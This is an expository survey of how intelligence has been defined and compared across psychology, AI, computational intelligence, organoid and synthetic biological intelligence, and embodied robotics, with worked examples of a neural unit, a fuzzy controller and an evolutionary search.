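# Defining and comparing intelligence across the fields of AI

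## What a definition of intelligence has to settle

In everyday speech, intelligence is the ability to learn, reason and cope with new problems. Psychologists have tested it in people for more than a century, and other researchers look for it in animals. Since the 1950s, engineers have claimed it for machines, at first for computer programs and robots, and more recently for living neurons in a dish and for materials that respond to their surroundings without a computer. These groups have never agreed on a definition and have often managed without one, but the lack of one matters when somebody wants to compare systems from different fields.

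*Toward a nomenclature consensus for diverse intelligent systems* (Kagan, Mahlis and colleagues, 2024) classes both large language models and organoids as intelligent systems. A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text, after being trained on a large amount of it. An organoid, in this context, is a clump of brain cells that researchers grow in a laboratory and can stimulate and record through electrodes. The model can draft a contract, but the organoid cannot read one and can at most change its firing in response to signals. The model cannot be tested for that response because it has no cells to stimulate.

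Someone who says the model is more intelligent than the organoid could mean that it does more of the things people find hard, which is clearly true. They could mean that its inner workings are closer to a brain's, which is false. Or they could mean that it learns more from the same amount of experience, which nobody can check until they find a way to give both the same experience. Whether the claim is true can therefore depend on the definition, even when everyone agrees on the facts.

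An agent is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them, whether animal, robot or program. Da Silveira and Lopes (2023), in *Intelligence across humans and machines*, take this notion from Russell and Norvig's standard AI textbook, where sensors bring information in and actuators carry actions out. The environment is whatever the agent senses and acts on. For a chess program, it is the board and the opponent's moves. An operational definition says what to measure to decide whether, or how far, a word applies.

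### How psychology came to measure first

Psychologists had mental tests before they had a theory of what the tests measured. In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman studied the correlations among scores on different mental tests and marks in school subjects. People who do well in one tend to do well in the others. Da Silveira and Lopes describe his model as splitting each score into a general factor, *g*, which enters into every test, and a specific factor unique to that test.

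A person's standardised score on test 1 can be written as a₁g + s₁, where *g* is the general factor, a₁ is its weight in that test and s₁ is the part specific to the test. Scores on the other tests have the same form. If the specific parts are uncorrelated with *g* and with one another, the correlation between tests 1 and 2, r₁₂, is a₁ × a₂. So for any four tests r₁₂ × r₃₄ = r₁₃ × r₂₄, since both sides multiply the same four weights. With weights of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, both products are about 0.30. Spearman could check such equations against real marks, and where they roughly fitted, a single common factor was enough to explain the pattern. But the equations fit equally well whether that factor is some kind of mental energy or a good upbringing, so they leave open what it is. The American psychologist Arthur Jensen later defined intelligence by the procedure itself, as the first principal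 component of a very large and varied set of mental tasks, meaning the weighted total that captures as much as possible of the variation among the people tested.

Alfred Binet developed his intelligence test in Paris for a practical purpose, to find children who had trouble learning. According to *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), the 1905 test had 30 short tasks, such as naming parts of the body, comparing weights and counting coins, and Binet scored each child against others of the same age. Macmillan's *The Practice and Theory of Intelligence Testing* reports that he kept a question only if pupils whom teachers rated highly got it right more often than pupils they rated low. Binet knew this was circular, because he was using teachers' opinions to build a measure that was meant to improve on them, but the test still predicted school performance.

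During the First World War, intelligence testing spread beyond schools when the US Army tested its recruits. The teaching site History Matters credits the programme with raising the standing of psychology, then a young profession, and with starting a public dispute. In *The Mystery Of The "A" Men*, the journalist Walter Lippmann (1922) objected that an intelligence test is nothing like a foot rule, because people have learned to isolate length, whether in soldiers, bricks or chlorine molecules, but not intelligence. Comparing a language model with an organoid would require isolating intelligence in the same way.

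In *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923), the psychologist Edwin Boring wrote that "intelligence is what the tests test." He reasoned carefully to this definition, though people usually quote it as a joke or a confession. When a large group takes a test twice, the scores hardly change; when the group takes a different test, people come out in nearly the same order; and children tend to keep their rank as they grow. Boring concluded that there was something stable to study, but that the only safe name for it was the capacity to do well in the tests, until further observation allowed a wider definition. He would have preferred a technical term to "intelligence" because the word's ordinary meaning is much broader.

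Sternberg and Kaufman, in *Human abilities*, call this definition empty and circular. They are right if it is meant to explain what intelligence is, but Boring offered it as a starting point. He wrote that an animal's performance in a maze is not a test of intelligence in this sense unless it correlates with the existing tests. Establishing that correlation requires subjects who can take both, and rats cannot take the army examination. By the same rule, an organoid has no intelligence score, rather than a low one.

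In the 1940s Raymond Cattell, who worked on intelligence testing, began to separate fluid intelligence, a general ability to deal with unfamiliar problems, from crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and skill a person has built up. An adolescent may match an adult in fluid intelligence but have much less crystallised intelligence. Legg and Hutter remark that these are two different meanings of "intelligence". The distinction comes up again whenever somebody asks whether a machine that knows a great deal is therefore intelligent.

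According to an EBSCO research guide, the *Journal of Educational Psychology* printed fourteen leading investigators' views on intelligence in 1921, and Robert Sternberg and Douglas Detterman collected the views of twenty-four experts in 1986. In 1921, Lewis Terman defined intelligence as abstract thinking. He complained that "general adaptability," the German psychologist William Stern's proposal, does not specify which adaptations are worth more. Edward Thorndike, in *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, defined intellect as the power to respond well, judged by truth or fact, and spent most of his space on the limits of measuring it. He thought that a good score from a 12-year-old boy would predict his book-learning rather accurately, his thinking about machines and crops less accurately, and his understanding of people perhaps less accurately still. He also doubted that intellect could be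 cleanly separated from the body, since a great scholar may owe part of his achievement to eye muscles that make reading easy. By 1986 the experts had added metacognition, a person's grasp of their own thinking, but they were no nearer to agreement.

Testing went on regardless, and it succeeded by its own standards. Legg and Hutter describe IQ tests as among the most stable in psychology and as good predictors of academic performance. But everyone who took them was human, and school results provided an outside check on whether the scores were meaningful. No such check exists for animals. Legg and Hutter note that if intelligence were measured by the number of surviving offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth.

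### A goal for machines, without a definition

The founders of AI adopted the word "intelligence" without trying to define it, and the British mathematician Alan Turing avoided a definition deliberately. His *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) begins with the question whether machines can think, but drops it within a paragraph because defining "think" by common usage would mean settling the question by opinion poll. Turing replaced the question with a game in which a man and a woman, both out of sight, exchange typed messages with an interrogator who has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. He expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players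 correctly after five minutes.

Success in Turing's game counts in a machine's favour, but failure proves little. Turing conceded that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does, and such a machine could lose. He answered that nobody need worry about this objection if a machine did play well. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Pei Wang makes the point that failure proves little against those who treat the game as the definition of AI. The game also excludes physical skills, such as a robot hand's grip, because Turing wanted typed messages to separate a person's intellectual capacities from the physical ones. He admitted only digital computers as players, which rules out an organoid.

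Five years later the new field got its name from a grant application. McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955), in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, asked for two months and ten men to work on the conjecture that a machine can in principle simulate every feature of intelligence, because people can describe each feature precisely enough. They listed seven topics:

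- automatic computers
- the use of language
- networks of neurons
- the size of a calculation
- self-improvement
- abstraction
- randomness and creativity

They did not say why these seven were parts of one thing. They came closest to a definition on a mailing list circulated after the workshop, where McCarthy and colleagues described the problem as making a machine behave "in ways that would be called intelligent if a human were so behaving." The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* observes that such formulations avoid the question of whether behavior that shows intelligence in a person also shows it in a machine.

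This was a workable way to start a research programme. Wang, who has spent much of his career arguing for a proper definition, grants that nobody can suspend research until there is one. But he also says that because AI researchers had only vague ideas of intelligence to guide them, they ended up without common standards for evaluating systems or recognising progress, and that theorem proving, vision, robotics and other areas grew into subfields with different theoretical foundations.

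### Seventy definitions and what they share

In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) gathered 71 definitions, of which 18 came from dictionaries, encyclopedias and professional bodies, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. They concluded that three features recur. Intelligence is a property of an individual agent that interacts with an environment, it is related to the agent's success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent can adapt to different goals and environments. They combined these features into their own definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

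The definitions do overlap, most of all among AI researchers, nearly all of whom mention goals, success or adaptation in some form. But the overlap is partly a result of how Legg and Hutter, who collected the definitions, interpreted them. They say that many of the definitions agree when "suitably interpreted," and they already had a mathematical measure that they wanted the common core to support. Several definitions are hard to fit to that core. V. A. C. Henmon counted "knowledge possessed" as part of intelligence, without mentioning a goal. Joseph Peterson called intelligence a biological mechanism, which would exclude a language model. Hans Eysenck proposed three meanings: the biology of the brain, its expression in everyday life, and the score on a test.

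### Four choices

Most of the remaining disagreement is about four questions. They are largely independent, so two people can agree on three and still rank the same two systems in opposite orders.

**Behaviour or mechanism.** Wang describes an agent by what it perceives, the internal states it goes through and what it does, then asks which of these must resemble a human's. Simulating the brain requires all three to match. Turing's game requires only the perceptions and actions to match. A looser standard requires only that the machine's solutions to particular problems be like a person's. The loosest in this respect requires only that the machine's behaviour follow from its whole history of experience by broadly the same rules as a person's.

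A definition of intelligence has to settle whether to judge a system by its behaviour or its mechanism. A program that solves a puzzle by trying every possibility gives faultless answers, but most people would hesitate to call it intelligent because of how it finds them. The roboticist Oliver Brock (2024) favours mechanism for a different reason in *Intelligence as Computation*. He argues that behaviour can vary without limit as conditions change, while the physical mechanism that produces it is finite and therefore a better object of study. A long-standing objection is that focusing on mechanism can exclude systems that work well in a different way, just as engineers who insist on flying as birds do will reject good aircraft. Both approaches have difficulty comparing the language model with the organoid, because comparing behaviour requires a task they share and comparing mechanisms requires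 a description that fits both silicon and cells.

**Present performance or learning.** A young child learns faster than an adult but makes more mistakes, so whether the child is as intelligent depends on whether intelligence means present performance or the ability to learn. Legg and Hutter call this a fundamental point of divergence and trace it to how long an agent is given to solve a problem. An agent that solves a hard problem immediately may have met it before, and one that solves it after unlimited attempts may only have been patient. Legg and Hutter want to credit an agent for learning as quickly as the problem allows. Ordinary IQ tests do not measure this directly, since they pose one-off questions. A dynamic test would, by giving feedback after each answer and observing how the person uses it, but it takes far more of an examiner's time and leaves more room for the examiner's bias.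 With machines, a program can be the examiner. The choice matters for the pair above because the model has already been trained on an enormous amount of text, while an organoid has little to show except change. Kagan and colleagues count learning among the terms that researchers can measure, through changes in observable behaviour.

**A degree or a threshold.** Wang thinks intelligence should be a matter of degree, and most people who compare animals talk as if it were. But if the scale has no lower end, so that every process that solves a problem needs some intelligence, then all of computer science is AI. Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford accepted that conclusion in 1995, but it means the term no longer distinguishes AI from the rest of computer science. Thresholds tend to move. When people define AI as doing what only human minds can do, each success removes a task from the list. Artificial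 general intelligence, the label that now attracts the most attention, means a machine ability of human breadth or more, and it has no agreed threshold.

The definition also determines whether intelligence has an upper limit. If intelligence is the set of problems a system can solve, machines can keep surpassing people indefinitely. Wang argues that if it is a set of principles for making the best of one's experience, a machine that follows them may be more powerful than a person at particular problems, but there is no higher kind of intelligence.

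**Human-relative or universal.** An IQ is a person's position within a group. Stern's original version divided a child's mental age by the actual age, so that a 10-year-old who performed like a typical 12-year-old scored 120; the modern version places people on a bell curve around 100. Neither version transfers to machines, because some machines may outperform others by many orders of magnitude and each new generation would shift the average. Legg and Hutter therefore ask for an absolute measure that favours no particular senses, goals or hardware. Such a measure is hard to build because people still choose the tasks. Rats, for example, learn some relationships much more readily by smell than through other senses, so an experimenter who relies on lights will underrate them. Wang also limits how universal a definition can be, arguing that one that no longer fits an ordinary human being describes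 something other than intelligence.

### Why the terms stay apart

Some of the division comes from a legitimate difference in research goals. Psychologists, as Da Silveira and Lopes point out, studied intelligence to learn how people differ, while AI researchers wanted to reproduce what people have in common. A measure for ranking schoolchildren and a blueprint for a machine therefore can't substitute for each other.

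The other uses of a definition are social. A name helps to raise money and gather people, as it has from the beginning. The Dartmouth proposal asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500, and the Wikipedia article *Dartmouth workshop* records that the foundation's Robert Morison had been unsure whether there would be money for such a visionary project. Once a field exists, its definition also helps journal and conference reviewers decide whether a paper is in scope. Wang observes that "what AI researchers have been doing" is a handy rule for this, though useless as a project's goal. He says researchers whose careers are in vision or planning treat "AI" as an optional label, adding or dropping it as its public image changes. For a long time the mainstream did not take talk of thinking machines seriously, and those who still wanted to build them came back under new names, which Wang calls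 a new brand for an old dream.

Brock finds the same habit in robotics. Computational intelligence, the field of neural networks, fuzzy systems and evolutionary computation, has a professional society that publishes its own definition. The researchers who define embodied AI, the training of models to perceive and act through robots or simulated bodies, concede that it overlaps with robotics but insist that its different focus makes it a separate research area. Brock does not accept that a different focus is enough. He says that some colleagues use "intelligence" as a marketing gimmick, and he cites an article with "embodied" and "intelligence" in its title and neither word in its text. Wang and Brock are both insiders, Wang with his own definition to promote and Brock with a unified view that he declines to call a definition, and their testimony does not show how much of the split comes from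 careers and how much from ideas. Kagan and colleagues, who want researchers from all these fields to agree on a common vocabulary through rounds of anonymous consultation, have interests as well. Researchers sign up on the website of Cortical Labs, the company where Kagan works.

Fields can use the same word differently without harm if they rarely need each other's results. Da Silveira and Lopes give the example of "structure," which means one thing to a civil engineer and another to a psychologist. They think intelligence is different because the fields that use the word have closely related applications. Kagan and colleagues, for example, describe the builders of language models and of organoids as working toward a shared goal of generally intelligent systems. Neither group can meaningfully claim to be closer to that goal until both mean the same thing by "generally intelligent."

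## Finding out which meaning is in use: computational and neural intelligence

"Computational intelligence" can mean a group of methods, an ability that a program has, or one part of a robot. "Neural intelligence" can mean what animal brains produce, what anything built of neurons produces, or a research programme that uses living cells as computers. Authors do not always say which meaning they intend, and a robot can have a lot of computational intelligence in one sense and none in another.

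### Bezdek's definition

The term "computational intelligence" is older than its definition. According to the *Preface* (1994) to *Computational Intelligence: Imitating Life*, a book of papers from a congress, Gordon McCalla and Nick Cercone apparently coined the term, and it was already the title of a journal. The congress combined three conferences, on neural networks, fuzzy systems and evolutionary computation. Its organisers had planned to use "Intelligent Systems", but AI researchers already had a specific meaning for that phrase, so James Bezdek, a specialist in pattern recognition, suggested "Computational Intelligence".

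Bezdek published a first definition in 1992, and *Machine Learning Construction* (2019) gives the fuller version. A system is computationally intelligent when it deals only with numerical data, has a component that recognises patterns, and does not use knowledge in the sense AI researchers gave the word. It must also show, or begin to show, adaptivity, fault tolerance, and a speed and error rate close to a person's. Bezdek set no figure for any of these four, so whether a system qualifies depends mostly on the conditions about data, patterns and knowledge.

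The ban on knowledge is meant to exclude symbolic AI, in which programmers write down what people know as facts and rules and the program reasons from them. A program that finds engine faults with the rule "if the engine turns over but does not start, check the fuel" uses knowledge in this sense, while one that has processed only thousands of vibration readings, each labelled healthy or faulty, does not. Zurada, Marks and Robinson (1994) report in the *Introduction* to the congress book that Bezdek calls what AI adds to the numbers "knowledge tidbits".

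Bezdek drew computational intelligence as a box inside artificial intelligence, which was itself inside biological intelligence. In IEEE Systems, Man, & Cybernetics Magazine (2016), he insisted that he had meant the nesting literally, so that adding knowledge tidbits to computational intelligence produces AI. He had also worried about what he called "seductive semantics", meaning words such as "neural", "cognitive" and "adaptive" that suggest far more about an algorithm than theory or tests support. He used "computational intelligence" for the lowest level of his scheme, the plain processing of numbers, so it's awkward that the term contains the word "intelligence" and that one of its conditions is adaptivity.

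Zurada and colleagues did not accept that computational intelligence was a part of AI. As evidence, they reported that only 14 per cent of the entries on AI in INSPEC, a database of physics and engineering publications, also came under computational intelligence. They had searched for AI using phrases such as "expert system", and for computational intelligence using neural networks, fuzzy systems, genetic algorithms, evolutionary programming and artificial life. The count shows that authors who used one vocabulary seldom used the other, but not that their systems differed in kind. The search also defined computational intelligence by a list of methods instead of by Bezdek's conditions.

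Other researchers treated adaptation as central. Russ Eberhart wrote that computational intelligence and adaptation were nearly synonymous, and David Fogel argued that any definition containing the word "intelligence" had to include evolutionary adaptation. Bezdek tried again to define the term in 1998, but by his account in IEEE Systems, Man, & Cybernetics Magazine, the academic community rejected the attempt because it wanted more from the term than he was willing to offer.

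### The three pillars

Computational intelligence came to be defined by a list of methods. The Computational Intelligence Society of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body, defines the field, in a passage Brock quotes, as "the theory, design, application and development of biologically and linguistically motivated computational paradigms". The society names neural networks, fuzzy systems and evolutionary computation as the three traditional pillars. Neural networks and evolutionary computation are the biologically motivated methods, and fuzzy systems are linguistically motivated because they turn words such as "warm" into numbers.

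The EOLSS encyclopedia entry *computational intelligence* describes **a neural network** as many simple units joined by weighted connections, with a learning algorithm that adjusts the weights. For example, a single unit might flag junk email using two inputs. The first is 1 if the sender is unknown, and the second is the share of capital letters, here 0.5. The weights are 0.2 and 0.4, and the unit flags a message if the weighted total exceeds 0.5. For a message from an unknown sender, the total is 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the unit doesn't flag it. If the message was junk, a simple learning rule adds a tenth of each input to its weight. The weights become 0.3 and 0.45, and the total rises to 0.525, so the unit would now flag the same message. Practical networks have many more weights and subtler rules, but they also learn by correcting weights after errors.

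**A fuzzy rule** lets a statement be partly true. Suppose a fan has two rules, to run at 100 per cent if the room is warm and at 20 per cent if it is cool. The designer decides that "warm" is wholly false at 20°C and wholly true at 30°C, with its truth rising evenly in between, and that "cool" is its opposite. At 26°C the room is warm to degree 0.6 and cool to degree 0.4. The controller weights the two speeds by these degrees and runs the fan at 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20 = 68 per cent.

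**An evolutionary search** keeps a population of candidate answers, discards the worst and makes new ones from the best. Suppose the task is to find the largest open box that can be folded from a 12 cm square of card after cutting an equal square out of each corner. The program tries cuts of 1.5, 3, 4 and 5 cm and gets volumes of about 122, 108, 64 and 20 cubic centimetres. It drops the two worst, averages the two survivors to get 2.25 cm, and randomly changes the 3 cm cut to 2.6 cm. The new boxes hold about 127 and 120 cubic centimetres. Further rounds should get closer to the best cut, 2 cm, which gives 128.

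All three programs belong to computational intelligence only because of how they work. The fan controller does a little arithmetic on one temperature. It never learns, so it will always run the fan at 68 per cent at 26°C. A student who knows calculus can find the 2 cm cut exactly, without any population of boxes, yet calculus is not on the list. So when a paper reports that a product "uses computational intelligence", the reader learns about its method but not what it can do.

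Duch points out in *What is Computational Intelligence and what could it become?* that the society's definition also excludes chess programs based on heuristic search, even though they play better than any human. These programs examine many possible moves and use rules of thumb to judge them. If programmers replaced the hand-written formula that scores each position with a small neural network, the program would meet the definition, even if it played no better.

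Duch surveyed the journals and textbooks with "computational intelligence" in their titles and found that they had no content in common. The oldest of the journals covers logic, reasoning and planning, which is the symbolic AI that Bezdek wanted to keep out. One textbook with the term in its title is also about logic, and it concedes that the established name for its subject is artificial intelligence. Duch called the field "a bag of tricks" and wanted to define it by its problems, just as physics is defined as the study of nature, whatever instruments it uses. He proposed that the field study problems for which no effective algorithm exists. AI would then be the part of computational intelligence that deals with higher cognition, which reverses Bezdek's scheme, where computational intelligence is part of AI.

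Bezdek's conditions do not fully explain why these three methods were grouped together, because fuzzy systems fit them badly. The rules for the fan, for example, came from a person's knowledge of fans. Zurada and colleagues also found that 22 per cent of the publication entries on fuzzy systems came under expert systems as well, compared with 12 per cent under neural networks. In 1996 Walter Karplus, president of the council that became the IEEE society, gave a more social reason for the grouping, saying that classical system and control theorists had shunned all three methods. The methods were also decades older than the label. Bezdek dates neural networks to 1943, evolutionary computation to 1954 and fuzzy sets to 1965.

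Bezdek came to think the vagueness of "computational intelligence" was harmless. In IEEE Systems, Man, & Cybernetics Magazine, he compares the term to "mathematics" or "physics", a broad heading that covers specialties, and calls the old argument over whether the field is part of AI pretty much moot. But he admits that if a professor claims to have worked in computational intelligence for 35 years, outsiders will have no clear idea what the professor does.

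### How the term is used now

IEEE still defines the field by the three pillars, and its topic page *Computational intelligence* calls the field a branch of AI. The IEEE Computational Intelligence Society has long counted deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, as part of its subject, and The Bridge's *IEEE Computational Intelligence Society* (2018) describes the society as the home of deep learning. The large language models of 2026 are deep neural networks, so they count as computational intelligence under the three-pillar definition. They are hard to classify under Bezdek's conditions because they compute only with numbers, but those numbers represent text in which people wrote down what they know.

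Da Silveira and Lopes use the term more loosely, without clearly separating it from "artificial intelligence", and mention ChatGPT and the image generator Dall-E as systems that strengthened its reputation. The term can also refer to an ability. *Do Artificial Intelligence Systems Understand?* (2022) informally defines a system's computational intelligence as its ability to learn, from data or observations, how to solve a specific task efficiently and accurately. By this definition, the junk-mail unit has a little computational intelligence and the fan controller has none, although both belong to the field. The definition does not require understanding, because a program can infer a sequence of steps from data without understanding what the data mean.

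Robotics papers may use "computational intelligence" in yet another sense. *Physical intelligence as a new paradigm* (Sitti, 2021) divides an agent's intelligence between its brain and its body. Computational intelligence is what the brain, or a robot's processor, contributes, and physical intelligence is what the body's material and shape contribute. A robot that steers by hand-written rules running on a chip would have computational intelligence in this sense, although its method is not on the IEEE list. The box-folding search would have none, because no agent is involved. A swimming machine the size of a single cell would also have none, because it is too small to carry a processor, even if its designers had used an evolutionary search to find its shape.

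Sitti lists computation among the things a body can do, so his term "computational intelligence" does not simply refer to computing. He also grants that an octopus has computational intelligence embedded in its body, in the small brain of each arm, so the term does not separate the head from the limbs either. In that passage he applies the term to an animal, but elsewhere in the same article he calls what animals have "neural intelligence".

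### Three uses of "neural intelligence"

For Sitti, neural intelligence is the biological counterpart of computational intelligence. Animals evolved it along with their nervous systems, beginning about 500 million years ago with the scattered nerve nets of jellyfish and comb jellies. He relates its level to brain size, the number and packing of neurons, and the speed at which signals travel, among other things. Plants, fungi, sponges and slime moulds have no neurons, so any intelligent behaviour they show must come from their bodies. An artificial neural network has no neural intelligence in this sense, however well it performs.

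Brock records a wider use of "neural intelligence", which covers every intelligent system that computes with neurons, living or artificial. Under this use, a language model has neural intelligence, and an organoid might too. Brock treats neural intelligence as a subcategory of computational intelligence, while Sitti treats the two as counterparts, so their schemes are incompatible. The passage Brock quotes to illustrate the term is about the brains of biological organisms, which fits Sitti's narrower use better.

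The wide use relies on "neuron" meaning roughly the same thing in both cases. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (Patel, Tanveer and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to doubt this. A standard artificial unit adds up weighted inputs and applies a threshold, as the junk-mail unit did. The branches of a living neuron also filter signals by where and when they arrive. Researchers needed an artificial network with five to eight hidden layers to reproduce the input and output of one such cell, a pyramidal neuron. When they removed the effect of one type of receptor, which amplifies signals that arrive together, a single layer was enough. One cell is therefore far more complicated than one artificial unit, so counting neurons is a poor way to compare large networks of the two kinds, though this does not settle what either kind can do.

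The third use concerns research programmes that grow neurons in a laboratory and connect them to computers. These programmes usually have their own names, and the two best known are synthetic biological intelligence and organoid intelligence.

The group at Cortical Labs uses the term **synthetic biological intelligence**, which it applied in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* to a culture of neurons that played the video game Pong. *The technology, opportunities, and challenges of Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (Kagan, Gyngell and colleagues, 2023) defines it broadly as the result of deliberately combining biological and silicon materials outside a living body for the purpose of "goal-directed or otherwise intelligent behavior". The system works in a loop in which electrodes record the cells' activity, a computer applies it to a real or simulated environment, and the cells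 receive signals about what changed. The definition excludes brain-computer interfaces because those involve whole organisms. Because it includes the builders' purpose, a culture made for goal-directed behaviour could qualify before showing any. But Kagan and colleagues also use the term for the intelligence that such cultures display, and a culture that learned nothing would have no synthetic biological intelligence in that sense.

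*Opportunities and Challenges of Brain-on-a-Chip Interfaces* credits Thomas Hartung and his team with coining the term **organoid intelligence**. The report of the programme's first workshop, *First Organoid Intelligence (OI) workshop to form an OI community*, states the aim of harnessing the biological capabilities of brain organoids for "biocomputing and synthetic intelligence" by connecting them to computer technology. Hartung and colleagues (2024), in *Brain organoids and organoid intelligence*, define it as the development of biologically inspired intelligent systems from human brain organoids and other biological components. Both statements describe what researchers are trying to build, so someone can work in the field for years with organoids that have never learned a task. Much of the promise also comes from the human brain rather than from organoids, which do not have the same abilities.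 The workshop report opens with the efficiency of the human brain, which runs on 20 watts.

Usage had not settled by 2025. An editorial, *Intersection between the biological and digital*, sets organoid intelligence and synthetic biological intelligence side by side, while Patel and colleagues make the first a subset of the second, alongside a more controlled variety called bioengineered intelligence. Under their scheme, a flat layer of neurons can count as synthetic biological intelligence without being an organoid. *Emerging brain organoids*, a review from the same year, describes organoid intelligence as a combination of organoid technology and artificial intelligence in which algorithms analyse how the organoids behave, so "intelligence" may refer here to the software.

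The related label NeuroAI also has more than one meaning. Patel and colleagues use it for the whole area where neuroscience meets AI, including living cultures, brain-like chips and brain-inspired programs. Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, use it for AI that draws on neuroscience. Under either meaning, a NeuroAI system may contain no living cells.

### Questions that separate the meanings

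A paper's introduction and methods usually contain enough to answer these:

- **Is the term a heading or a property?** "We apply computational intelligence to bridge design" refers to the field, and probably to one of its three pillars. "The robot's computational intelligence" refers to something the robot has.
- **What does the author contrast it with?** A contrast with rules and stored knowledge points to Bezdek, and a contrast with the body points to Sitti. If there is no contrast, the author may simply mean AI.
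- **Would a processor running hand-written rules count?** It would for Sitti. It would not under Bezdek's definition, and on the IEEE list it would count only if the rules were fuzzy or part of another listed method.
- **Do the neurons have to be alive?** If artificial ones count, the author is using the wide sense that Brock records, and a language model qualifies.
- **Would a culture that had learned nothing still count?** If so, the term names a research programme or its purpose, and evidence of learning has to come from the results.
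- **Which part changed during the experiment?** In a system that joins cells to software, the cells may have adapted, or the program that reads their signals may have, or both. A claim about neural intelligence in living cells needs evidence that the cells did.

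## Finding out which meaning is in use: embodied, physical and mechanical intelligence

Researchers who attribute part of an agent's intelligence to its limbs, skin and surroundings speak of embodied, physical, mechanical, morphological and, lately, material-based intelligence. In recent years machine-learning researchers have also used "embodied" and "physical" for robots whose abilities come almost entirely from a large trained model. Either word can therefore refer to abilities that come from a robot's body or from its software.

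### Brooks's case against internal models

In the first decades of AI, researchers tried to make robots act intelligently by giving them an internal model of their surroundings. Sensors fed the model, a program used it to make a plan, and motors carried out the plan. Hoffmann and Patni (2025), in *Embodied AI in Machine Learning*, say that these robots never really worked. The robot has to keep its model accurate as the world changes, which AI researchers call the frame problem. If somebody moves a chair while the robot is planning, for example, the plan relies on the chair's old position. The robot also has to connect the model's symbols to real objects, which researchers call the symbol-grounding problem.

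Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Representation*, proposed doing without a central model, concluding that for very simple kinds of intelligence it is "better to use the world as its own model." A conventional controller has separate units for perception, planning and movement, which pass representations to one another. Brooks built his from parallel "activity producers", each of which connects perception directly to action. A wheeled robot, for example, might have three layers. The lowest steers away from anything close, the next makes the robot wander, and the top one sends it towards distant open space. All three run at once, and a higher layer can override a lower one. No layer needs a map of the room, so when somebody moves a chair, the lowest layer steers around it. Brooks called this design a subsumption architecture, and his robots ran unsupervised in ordinary offices.

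Hoffmann and Patni mention forerunners of the idea, including Grey Walter's light-seeking machines of the 1950s and Valentino Braitenberg's two-wheeled vehicles, in which sensors connect directly to motors. If each of two light sensors drives the wheel on the opposite side, a lamp on the left makes the right wheel turn faster, so the vehicle swings left and speeds up as it approaches. It seems to be attacking the lamp, although it contains only two sensors, two motors and some wire.

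Brooks's robots showed that a robot can avoid obstacles and wander around an office without a central model. Other researchers disputed whether harder tasks could be done without one. Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, granted that "a startling amount of intelligent activity" needs no reasoning, but argued that theories of perception, learning and control all need representations. Brooks thought critics had exaggerated his position. A later history with the same title as his paper, *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes him as allowing a robot "partial models of the world" while rejecting explicit goals and the representation schemes of traditional AI.

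*Intelligence without Robots*, another reply to Brooks, questioned the need for a physical machine. It argued that an operating system or a database is also a real environment, and that experiments there cost much less. A program that reads and changes files senses its environment and acts on it, so it counts as an agent for this comparison. The programs that now write, run and repair software work in such environments. Anyone who accepts this reply can keep Brooks's emphasis on interaction without requiring a physical body.

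### Controller, body and environment

In *How the Body Shapes the Way We Think* (2006), which has a foreword by Brooks, Pfeifer and Bongard extend his approach from robots to intelligence in general. They argue that an agent's behaviour comes from its controller, body and environment together, so nobody can explain it by studying the brain alone.

They decline to define intelligence. They say the everyday idea covers too much, and that whether to call a dog's catching a Frisbee intelligent is "largely a matter of taste". But they do say that any agent people find intelligent complies with the physical and social rules of its environment and exploits those rules to behave in diverse ways. Everything that walks has to comply with gravity and friction. An agent that also uses them to ride a bicycle and pour a beer will seem more intelligent than one that only walks or only plays chess.

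Pfeifer and Bongard are stricter about embodiment. They ascribe intelligence only to physical systems that people can observe interacting with the environment, and they class computer programs as disembodied. This rules out a language model, however well it performs. An organoid that plays a computer game is harder to classify, because its physical cells move a simulated paddle.

They use examples to argue that the body does some of the brain's work. When someone picks up a glass, their bare fingertips deform around it and make up for small errors in where the fingers land. With a thimble on every fingertip, the brain would have to place each finger much more carefully. In running, the springy tissue of the ankle stretches and recoils when the foot hits the ground, too fast for the nervous system to control every detail.

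Researchers can test such claims on robots by changing the body and the controller separately. In *The Implications of Embodiment for Behavior and Cognition*, Hoffmann and Pfeifer (2012) describe a passive dynamic walker, a pair of mechanical legs with no motor, sensor or processor. It can walk down a slope because its legs swing like pendulums and its leg lengths, foot shape and distribution of mass are right, but it works only on certain slopes. A later robot based on this design, built at Cornell University, has small motors and can walk on level ground. Its only sensors detect contact with the floor, and its controller sends on and off signals once per step.

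The Cornell robot is also very efficient. Engineers can measure a walker's efficiency by dividing the mechanical work its motors do by its weight times the distance it covers. Hoffmann and Pfeifer report about 0.055 for the Cornell robot, 0.05 for people and 1.6 for Honda's humanoid Asimo, which planned the path of every joint and enforced it with stiff, powerful motors. Asimo used roughly thirty times as much work as the Cornell robot for its weight and distance, but it could climb stairs. Judged on Pfeifer and Bongard's two features, the Cornell robot complies with physics extremely well but shows hardly any diversity.

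A body can carry information as well as save effort. Hoffmann and Pfeifer explain that a walking insect has no central controller for its legs. When one leg pushes backwards, the body moves forward, and the joints of every other leg on the ground bend or stretch at once. Sensors in those joints detect the change, so information about the push reaches the other legs through the ground, and the nervous system does not have to carry it from leg to leg.

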